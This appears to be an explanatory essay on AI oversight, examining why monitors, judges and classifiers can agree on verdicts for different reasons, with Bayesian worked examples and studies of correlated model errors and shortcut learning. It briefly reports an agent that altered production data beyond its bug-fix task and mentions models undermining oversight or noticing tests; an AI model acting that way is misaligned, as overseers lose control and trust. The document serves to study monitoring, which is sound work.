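# When AI Overseers Agree on the Verdict but Not on the Reason

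## Verdicts, reasons and the ways two overseers can agree

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do. People still do some of this checking, but AI systems now produce far more text and code than people can read, so developers hand much of the checking to other AI systems. Any person or system that does it is an overseer. An overseer gives a verdict, such as flag or pass, and often a reason. Two overseers can give the same verdict for different reasons, and how far they confirm each other depends partly on those reasons.

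A case from 2026 involves human overseers. On 14 August Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues ends that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

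Anthropic's own grounds were broader. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. The first, about capability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to undermine oversight without leaving traces. Other claims concern the models' dispositions. For instance, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training and its alignment assessment. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic thinks are likely to mitigate most kinds of harm but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment. So the two parties agree about capability but disagree about how well the other claims support the rating. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently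 ruling out misalignment", and unpublished examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR (2026) had raised a related doubt in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, that a model's noticing it is being tested may weaken the alignment assessment.

The difference matters because a reason based on limited capability covers only the models that METR judged and any weaker ones. A stronger model needs a new judgement. Good alignment training or working safeguards might carry over to the next model, though Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its case, that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. A reader who knew only that both parties had answered "low" might conclude that an outside body had endorsed Anthropic's safeguards, which is close to the opposite of what happened.

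METR's reviews of a related risk, that AI will automate research and development, suggest how quickly such a reason can stop holding. In May METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It found that an internal survey on model use showed little, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model was incapable of research and development in key domains. By November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again endorsed a low rating, this time for the July models, METR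 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Another reason not to count the October verdict as a separate measurement is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review could share any gaps in its evidence. They also described their review as relatively lightweight.

### The overseers and what they produce

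Most of the overseers in the research literature on this problem are AI systems, of four main kinds.

A classifier takes an input, such as text or an image, and assigns it a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Such classifiers normally give no explanation for the label.

A monitor reads a record of the commands an AI agent ran, the files it changed and sometimes the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. It outputs a flag or a suspicion score, often with a short note on what looked wrong. Some monitors review actions after they happen, while others can delay an action until someone has checked it.

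An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade answers. It reads a question, one or more answers and often a list of criteria, then gives a score or chooses the better answer. Developers commonly ask for a written justification too.

A reward model also scores another model's answers, but its scores are used to train that model, making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any error in the scoring can therefore become a pattern in that model's answers. A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. A generative reward model first writes an assessment and then gives its score or preference.

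These are roles more than types of machine, and the same language model can serve as a monitor at one time and a judge at another. The important difference here is whether any text comes with the verdict.

### Stated and operative reasons

Suppose an AI coding agent submits a change to an online shop's payment system. Two monitors, A and B, examine the change and both flag it. Monitor A adds a note that refunds have no upper limit.

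The flag is the verdict and the note is the stated reason. The operative reason is whatever feature of the case produced the flag. It may be the missing limit, or it may be that the change touches a file with "payment" in its name, and monitor A flags nearly every such change and then writes a note to justify the flag. The note would read the same either way. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason matches the operative one. Researchers test for it experimentally, for example by altering the feature that the note mentions and running the monitor again.

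Classifiers and scalar reward models have operative reasons but no stated ones. Something in the input moved the score, but the model gives no explanation, so a researcher has to infer the cause. Monitors, judges and generative reward models produce written explanations that researchers can compare. This makes them easier to study but also easier to misread, because a fluent explanation seems to show how the model reached its decision.

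An overseer is right for the wrong reason when it reaches a correct verdict on false, irrelevant or accidental grounds. Suppose the payment change is dangerous because it writes customers' card numbers to a log file, but monitor A flags it for lacking a refund limit, having overlooked the code that sets one. The flag is correct and the stated reason is false, but a scoring system that checks only flags would give monitor A full marks. If monitor A made the same mistake on the next change, and that change didn't log card numbers, it would raise a false alarm.

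### Four combinations

Two overseers can agree or differ in their verdicts, and separately agree or differ in their reasons. Wawer and Chudziak (2026) name the four resulting combinations in *Knowing When to Escalate*. They call it "divergent agreement" when the verdicts match but the reasons differ.

| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Same reason** | Convergent agreement: both monitors flag the change because refunds have no upper limit | Convergent disagreement: both note the missing limit, but A flags it and B thinks it minor and passes the change |
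| **Different reasons** | Divergent agreement: both flag the change, A for the missing limit and B for the logged card numbers | Divergent disagreement: A flags the missing limit, while B passes the change because it seems only to tidy the code |

Wawer and Chudziak studied content moderation using five agents that ran on one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano. They gave each agent a different outlook: preventing harm, reading the context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The verdict counted as shared if at least four of the five agents agreed. To compare the reasons, they used software to turn each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reasons counted as similar if the average similarity between these lists reached 0.72 (identical texts would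 score 1).

The agents reached the same verdict on 238 of 1,000 comments. Their reasons differed in 197 of those and were similar in 41, so agreement for different reasons was about five times as common as agreement for similar ones. A tally of votes would not have separated the two groups. The ratio depends a good deal on the design, because the prompts steered the agents towards different considerations and the threshold of 0.72 was the one that best identified comments on which human raters disagreed. Agents with identical instructions would probably produce a different ratio.

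The panel split on the other 762 comments, including 127 for which the agents gave similar justifications. One of these was a complaint that an unnamed group of people had lost touch with reality and was destroying what others had built. The agents cited much the same features, including a reference to a group, degrading language and a political context. Those concerned with harm and community norms recommended removing the comment, while those concerned with free expression and law recommended keeping it. Wawer and Chudziak use such patterns to decide which cases should go to a person. They also warn that the justifications may be rationalisations after the fact, so their four groups classify the agents' stated reasons, which may differ from the reasons behind the verdicts.

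People can also keep the same verdict while changing their reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which annotators judged whether a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choice. Later the same annotators judged the same statement against the photograph that the caption described. The researchers sorted 850 pairs of explanations by hand. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in another 157 the label stayed the same but the reason changed. The reason therefore changed in about 40% of the pairs where the label stayed the same and the raters could classify the reasons. This figure doesn't estimate how often two overseers' reasons differ, because each pair came from one person judging different evidence, and the items were ones on which the pattern of disagreement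 between annotators had shifted.

### Compatible and incompatible reasons

Overseers' reasons can differ in ways that call for quite different responses. In the payment example, suppose monitor A rejects the change because refunds have no upper limit, and monitor B rejects it because the code logs card numbers. Both reasons can be true, so the shop may well have two faults to repair. If monitor A turns out to be mistaken, monitor B's objection is still a reason to hold back the change. If the agent adds a refund limit and resubmits, it will have resolved only monitor A's objection.

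Suppose instead that monitor A's reason is that there is no refund limit, while monitor B's is that the limit exists but uses the wrong currency, so that a cap of 500 dollars works as a cap of 500 pounds. These reasons are incompatible because at most one can be right. At least one monitor has therefore misread the code, even if we don't know which. Both may have misread it, since the limit could exist and use the correct currency, in which case neither reason supports the flag they share. The repairs also differ, since A's reason calls for a new limit and B's for a currency conversion. An engineer who sees two flags and adds a new limit may leave the real fault in place.

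When two reasons are incompatible in this way, a reviewer can test both with one check, by opening the file and looking for the limit. Compatible reasons each need their own check.

Many differences are smaller than either of these. "Refunds are unbounded" and "there is no maximum refund amount" are the same reason in different words. A note that adds a line number, or points out that a refund could exceed the purchase price, gives the same reason in more detail. "Refund handling is unsafe" is vaguer, but the missing limit would make it true. None of these is a real disagreement, though a crude text comparison might count it as one.

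By this standard, Anthropic and METR gave compatible reasons, because the models could be both limited in capability and well aligned. METR said the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, but it did not claim that the models were misaligned.

### Agreement beyond chance

Before asking why two overseers agree, it helps to know whether they agree more than they would by luck. Raw percentages mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other, as it is for monitors, which pass most of what they see. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each verdict, then

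κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose monitors A and B each examine 100 code changes, with these results:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **A passes** | 5 | 85 |

The two monitors agree on 90 of the 100 changes, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each flags a tenth of the changes, so by chance both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the changes and both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes *p*ₑ 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. If monitor B were broken and passed everything, it would still agree with monitor A on 90 changes, but kappa would be 0.

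Researchers also apply kappa to judgements about reasons. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, a second rater independently sorted 101 of the explanation pairs and agreed with the first rater on 89.1% of them, for a kappa of 0.74. Those figures imply that the two would have agreed on about 58% by chance.

Kappa for verdicts doesn't measure whether the reasons agree. In the table above, both monitors flagged the same five changes. If their reasons conflicted on all five, as with the missing limit and the wrong currency, at least one monitor would have misread the code each time, but kappa would still be 0.44.

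## How much agreement proves when reasons match and when they differ

Kappa describes how two monitors behave over many cases, but an engineer looking at one code change that both monitors flagged needs to know how likely that change is to be bad. Bayes' rule gives that probability from a few rates. The rates below are illustrative, but the arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most.

### Two flags without reasons

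Suppose that 10% of an agent's code changes are bad, and that monitors A and B each flag 80% of the bad changes and 10% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 changes, 1,000 are bad and 9,000 are good. A flags 800 of the bad changes and 900 of the good ones. If we know only that A flagged a change, the probability that it is bad is 800/1,700, or 47%. Although A is fairly accurate, most of its flags are false alarms because good changes outnumber bad ones nine to one.

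If monitor B's mistakes are independent of A's, B is no more likely than usual to flag a good change that A flagged. B then flags 640 of the 800 bad changes that A flagged and 90 of the 900 good ones. Of the 730 changes that both monitors flagged, 640 (88%) are bad.

If B merely copies A's verdict, it flags the same 1,700 changes and the probability stays at 47%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

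odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | good).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 9. An independent flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so one flag gives odds of 8/9 (a probability of 47%) and two give 64/9, or about 7.1 (88%). A copied flag has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. For most real pairs of monitors, the second flag has a ratio between 1 and 8.

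### Adding the reasons

Suppose each flag now comes with a reason from a list of ten possible faults, and each bad change has exactly one of those faults. A monitor that flags a bad change names the true fault 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A monitor that flags a good change has no true fault to name, so it picks one of the ten at random.

On a bad change, the two monitors' reasons match if both name the true fault (probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both pick the same wrong one (probability 9 × (0.3/9)² = 0.01), for a total probability of 0.50. On a good change, they match with probability 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.50/0.10 = 5 for matching reasons and 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, for differing reasons.

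Of the 640 bad changes with two flags, 320 have matching reasons, as do 9 of the 90 good ones. A change with two flags and matching reasons is therefore bad with probability 320/329, or 97%. If the reasons differ, the probability is 320/401, or 80%. This is lower than the 88% for two flags when the reasons are unread, but far higher than the 47% for one flag.

Differing reasons weaken the diagnosis more than the verdict. Monitors name the true fault 95% of the time when their reasons match. When the reasons differ, there is a 67% chance that at least one monitor has named it, and each reason alone is right about a third of the time. In that case, an engineer would be sensible to hold the change back without relying on the first note to decide what to repair.

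The calculations so far assumed that each bad change has only one fault, so two different reasons could never both be right. Suppose instead that each bad change has two faults, such as the missing refund limit and the logged card numbers. A monitor that flags the change names each of them 35% of the time and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the other eight. The probability that the reasons match is now 2 × 0.35² + 8 × (0.3/8)², or about 0.26, and the probability that they differ is about 0.74. Reasons on good changes still differ 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for differing reasons is 0.74/0.90, or about 0.83. Differing reasons therefore lower the probability that the change is bad only from 88% to about 85%.

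### When false alarms share a cause

So far the monitors have picked their false reasons at random. Real monitors may well share a habit. For example, both might be more likely to flag any file with "payment" in its name and to cite a problem with refund limits as the reason. Classifiers are known to learn shortcuts like this. Suppose the monitors' reasons match 80% of the time when both flag a good change.

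Of the 90 good changes with two flags, 72 now have matching reasons and 18 have differing ones. The 640 bad changes still split evenly, 320 and 320, as in the one-fault example. The probability that a change with two flags is bad is therefore 320/392, or 82%, when the reasons match and 320/338, or 95%, when they differ. Agreement on the reason now slightly weakens the case that a change is bad, instead of strengthening it.

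Matching reasons raise confidence in a flag only if reasons match more often on true flags than on false ones. In this example, reasons match on half of true flags, so a match would lower confidence if reasons matched on more than half of false flags.

The calculation probably overstates how much agreement proves, because it held the verdict odds fixed. A habit that gives two monitors the same false reason will probably also make them raise false alarms on the same changes. Suppose that B wrongly flags half of the good changes that A wrongly flags, instead of a tenth. Then 450 good changes get two flags instead of 90, and two flags alone give 640/1,090, or 59%. Matching reasons lower this to 47%, exactly the same as with one flag.

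| Assumptions | Two flags, reasons unread | Reasons match | Reasons differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true fault, false reasons at random | 88% | 97% | 80% |
| Two true faults, false reasons at random | 88% | 95% | 85% |
| One true fault, false reasons match 80% of the time | 88% | 82% | 95% |
| The same, and the monitors also share more false alarms | 59% | 47% | 78% |

Anyone who uses such numbers, for instance to decide which flags a person should review first, has to know which row applies. Determining that requires a record of past false alarms that includes the reasons each monitor gave, not just the verdicts.

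### Why passing is different

Flagging a change means claiming that it has at least one fault, so one true fault justifies the flag even if the other monitor's objection is mistaken.

To pass a change is to judge that it has none of the ten faults. Suppose A passes a change because refunds have an upper limit, and B passes it because the code logs no card numbers. Both reasons may be true even if the change lets anyone request a refund without logging in. If either reason is false, the change has a fault and the pass was wrong, even if the other reason is true.

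Differing reasons therefore strengthen an agreed pass more than an agreed flag, provided that they reflect different checks. Suppose the ten faults are equally common, each bad change has one of them, and each monitor checks for five and never errs on those five. If A and B check for the same five, B adds nothing, because both pass the same 500 of the 1,000 bad changes, and 5.3% of the changes with two passes are bad. If B checks for the other five, no bad change gets two passes.

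Sometimes, however, a single reason rules out every fault. A change that only corrects the spelling in a comment can't leak card numbers or remove a refund limit. METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's low risk rating was closer to this kind, since a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe doesn't also need good safeguards. Such a reason can justify a pass by itself, but the whole verdict then depends on it being right.

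### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have long argued that a second piece of evidence is worth more when it differs from the first. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, define the thesis as the claim that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, call one reading of it very plausible, namely that positive results from several independent instruments confirm more than positive results from one.

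Claveau and Grenier distinguish two ways evidence can vary. The sources may have different causes of error, as two monitors might if their developers trained them on different data. Or the reports may be about different aspects of the case, such as refund limits and card numbers. Two overseers can have either kind of variety without the other.

The thesis has exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, which gives a positive result with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. A randomiser tends to give mixed results, so repeated identical answers from one instrument are some evidence that it works. That evidence can outweigh the benefit of using a second instrument.

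Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to modelling unreliable sources as randomisers and modelled them as systematically biased, so that they favour the same answer every time. This is probably a better model of an AI monitor, which will tend to flag the same file name each time it sees it. With biased sources, agreement was always stronger evidence when the sources were fully independent than when they were fully dependent. When Claveau allowed degrees of independence, less independent sources sometimes gave stronger evidence, but only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

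Claveau and Grenier then found exceptions even with sources that are probably reliable. In one example that follows from their formulas, a single monitor is 90% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it is equally likely to always report trouble or never report it, so there is a 5% chance that it always reports trouble. The monitor looks for warning signs that each appear in 20% of bad changes and 5% of good ones.

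If the monitor checks for the same sign twice and reports it both times, the probability of those reports is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.23 for a bad change and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.095 for a good one, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If it reports two different signs, the probabilities are 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.05 = 0.086 and 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.05 = 0.052, a ratio of 1.6. Starting from 10%, the repeated report raises the probability that the change is bad to 21%, while the two different reports raise it to 15%. The different reports raise it less because they also suggest that the monitor is unreliable. A reliable monitor would seldom find two separate rare signs in one change, even a bad one, while a monitor that always reports trouble would report both every time.

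Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. For overseers, the rule is more dependable when applied to differences in what causes their errors than to differences in what they test. In their comparisons, sources with wholly independent reliability always confirmed more than sources with wholly shared reliability, but testing different aspects sometimes confirmed less than testing the same one.

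### How often models make the same mistakes

The 88% figure for two flags depends heavily on the assumption that the overseers err independently. Most of the evidence on whether language models do so comes from exam questions, where researchers can compare wrong answers directly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models,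 even when their developers and architectures differed. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

People who write exams choose tempting wrong options, so even two students who had never met would share more errors than random guessing predicts. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore probably overstates how much common training contributes to the models' shared errors.

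A judge without an answer key accepts answers that match its own, so it also accepts mistakes it shares with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for this problem. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, and Cohen's kappa doesn't remove that kind of agreement, because it corrects only for how often each rater uses each label. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy instead:

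κₚ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products, then averages over all questions. A near miss, where one model gives an option 49% and the other gives it 51%, therefore hardly counts as disagreement. The expected agreement *c*ₑ is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

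*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × the average of 1/(*n* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options in a question. Take two models that are always fully confident, are right on 80% of four-option questions and agree on 75% of them. Then *c*ₑ is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and κₚ is 0.097/0.347, or about 0.28. A value of 0 would mean that they agree no more than independent models would.

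Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a more capable Llama model's.

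Across 130 models, mistakes grew more alike as capability rose. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause. This comparison is correlational, and CAPA, the similarity measure, works on choices between fixed options, so it can't distinguish two models that chose the same wrong option for the same reason from two that chose it for different reasons.

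### Panels of models

Newer models still share errors, though how many depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve the same problems separately. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 across families. Using models from different developers lowered the correlation, but most of it remained.

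Liu also derives how often a panel will agree on one wrong answer. Let *M* be the number of models and *s* the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. The rate is then

*s*ᴹ × P(all *M* models err).

The correlation affects the second factor, the chance that all the models err together. If four models each err on 20% of questions independently, all four err together on 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of them. With a correlation of 0.47, Liu's formula gives 6.4%, forty times as much. If *s* is one half, the correlated panel agrees on the same wrong answer for about 0.4% of questions.

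Unanimous panels were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers in mathematics tended to differ from one another, while some unanimous errors in science came from a convention all four models applied, such as reporting a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. These errors resemble the third row of the table above. Each model would probably have given the same reason, which would have made a wrong answer look better supported.

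Given such findings, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems with many AI agents, advises treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible red flag. Liu's results support a milder conclusion. The panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, which is low for models of this strength, so unanimity still roughly doubled the chance of a correct answer. Unanimity was good evidence, but much weaker than four independent votes would have been.

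### Monitors and judges at work

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) studies a task closer to oversight than answering exam questions. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted faults into real coding sessions and had 16 language models score 2,904 of the resulting records for severity, from 1 to 10. It then subtracted each score from a reference score and checked whether the models' errors were correlated. The correlation reached 0.78 within the Claude family and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern, so models from the same family don't always share errors.

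In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed production data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored it 5, partly because the damage was recoverable, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. With an alert threshold of 7, both Claude monitors would have let the session through, for much the same reason. Running one monitor repeatedly and averaging its scores also helped little, because averaging removes a model's random variation but not its bias.

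The reference scores came from other language models, although Apollo's staff agreed with them in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. An error in the reference would shift every monitor's apparent error in the same direction and create some correlation by itself. Such errors can't explain why the pattern was strong in two families and missing from the third.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, compared AI judges with human ones. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then rated how thoroughly each assessment covered the steps of the court's test. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also suits rating scales.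 Alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges but only 0.09 among the students. Yet each AI judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33.

The students' low alpha is partly an artefact of their narrow range of scores, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that the three AI judges share a mistake. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha can be low despite such close agreement when scores vary so little. The narrow range would also lower the correlation between judges and students. Raina and colleagues do think the judges follow a shared model pattern, but on conciseness the judges' alpha was only 0.08. The study does show that agreement among judges can be a poor guide to whether they agree with people.

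### The same wrong answer by different paths

None of these studies compares the reasoning behind a shared error. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) do so on a small scale in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*. They prompted a model to solve each problem in five ways, then had it compare pairs of its solutions and pick the better one. Software ranked the solutions from those choices. They repeated the ranking five times with different pairs and computed an instability score, which is 0 if the ranking never changes.

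In four reported cases, all five of Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions reached the same answer. One was an arithmetic problem with nested minus signs, where every solution gave −99,999 but the correct answer was 100,001. Four solutions had miscounted the signs and the fifth had grouped them wrongly. The model did not consistently judge any one solution best, and the instability score was 0.035, compared with about 0.001 on a similar problem that all five solutions got right.

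The other two cases came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that a model answers from supplied documents. In one, the model was asked which university a singing group came from. In all five solutions, it found the group's name but could not find the university in the documents, and said that the answer could not be determined. The expected answer was Indiana University. The score was below 0.001, the same as for a HotpotQA question that the model got right.

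The arithmetic case fits the first row of the table, where different reasons for the same verdict are a warning. It is weak evidence, because the model was comparing its own work and four of the five solutions made nearly the same mistake. But across the full arithmetic set, wrong answers tended to come with less stable rankings, while on HotpotQA the score had almost no relation to correctness. When all five solutions use the same reasoning, comparing them can't reveal the error, so someone has to look outside them, in this case for the missing document.

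## Classifiers that give the same labels from different features

Chaudhury and colleagues could compare Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions because the model had written them out. A classifier outputs only a label, so even if two classifiers agree on thousands of cases, we can't tell from their labels whether they use the same features. The usual way of training classifiers makes it quite likely that they use different ones.

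### How training leaves the features open

To train a classifier, a developer gives it labelled examples, and software adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it makes few mistakes. Training rewards a correct label regardless of which feature the classifier used to produce it.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on past changes to the online shop's code. Every bad change in the data edits a file with "payment" in its name and also lacks a refund limit, while no good change has either feature. A classifier could label all of these changes correctly using either feature alone. Some features are easier for a given type of model to learn, but when several are about equally easy, chance helps determine which one the classifier uses. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, both of which depend on the random seed, a number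 that developers usually choose arbitrarily.

The two classifiers give different labels when a change has one feature without the other. For example, if an agent edits a payment file that has a refund limit, the first classifier flags the change and the second passes it. Testing them on more changes from the same source won't reveal this difference, because the features occur together there too.

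D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which using a misleading feature improves the score. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photographs, and the ink recorded their judgement, so any classifier that scored as well as possible on those photographs would have used the ink.

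Under structural failure, retrained classifiers tend to make the same mistake for the same reason, so comparing them does not reveal it. With underspecification, they can agree for different reasons, and new data can expose the difference.

### Source tags and hospitals

Researchers call reliance on such shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

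The best-known example in machine learning comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. A deep neural network and a classifier using an older technique called Fisher vectors recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45% respectively. The researchers made heatmaps showing how much each part of a photograph contributed to the label. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

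The researchers confirmed the difference by editing the photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

The neural network also used a shortcut, partly recognising aeroplanes from the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges of the photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by eye and found it only when software grouped similar heatmaps. The same grouping showed that the Fisher vector classifier sometimes used the horse and rider, sometimes the hurdles at a riding event and sometimes the tag. A single classifier can therefore label some photographs correctly for good reasons and others for bad ones.

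A medical study shows how much a shortcut can inflate a classifier's score. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A neural network could correctly identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions.

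The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images only by hospital gave 0.861. A classifier trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The classifier therefore probably achieved much of its 0.931 by telling the hospitals apart.

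An experiment supports this reading. When Zech and colleagues selected patients so that pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the classifier did better on new images from those hospitals but not in Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar problem with classifiers that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

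### The HANS test

Researchers can run a cleaner test with language, because they can write sentences in which a shortcut must fail. In natural language inference, a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could label this pair correctly by using the grammar, or by checking that every important word in the second sentence also appears in the first.

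McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that MNLI, a widely used training set, rewards the second method, the word-overlap rule. In MNLI, 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 break it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second does not, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

They built a test called HANS to detect reliance on the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the first, a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a sentence implies any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of them.

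Four models of different designs, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were nearly perfect where the shortcuts worked but mostly scored below 10% where the shortcuts failed, although guessing would have scored 50%. The models had apparently learned much the same shortcuts, so they agreed on MNLI partly for the same bad reason. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the problem.

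### One hundred runs of the same model

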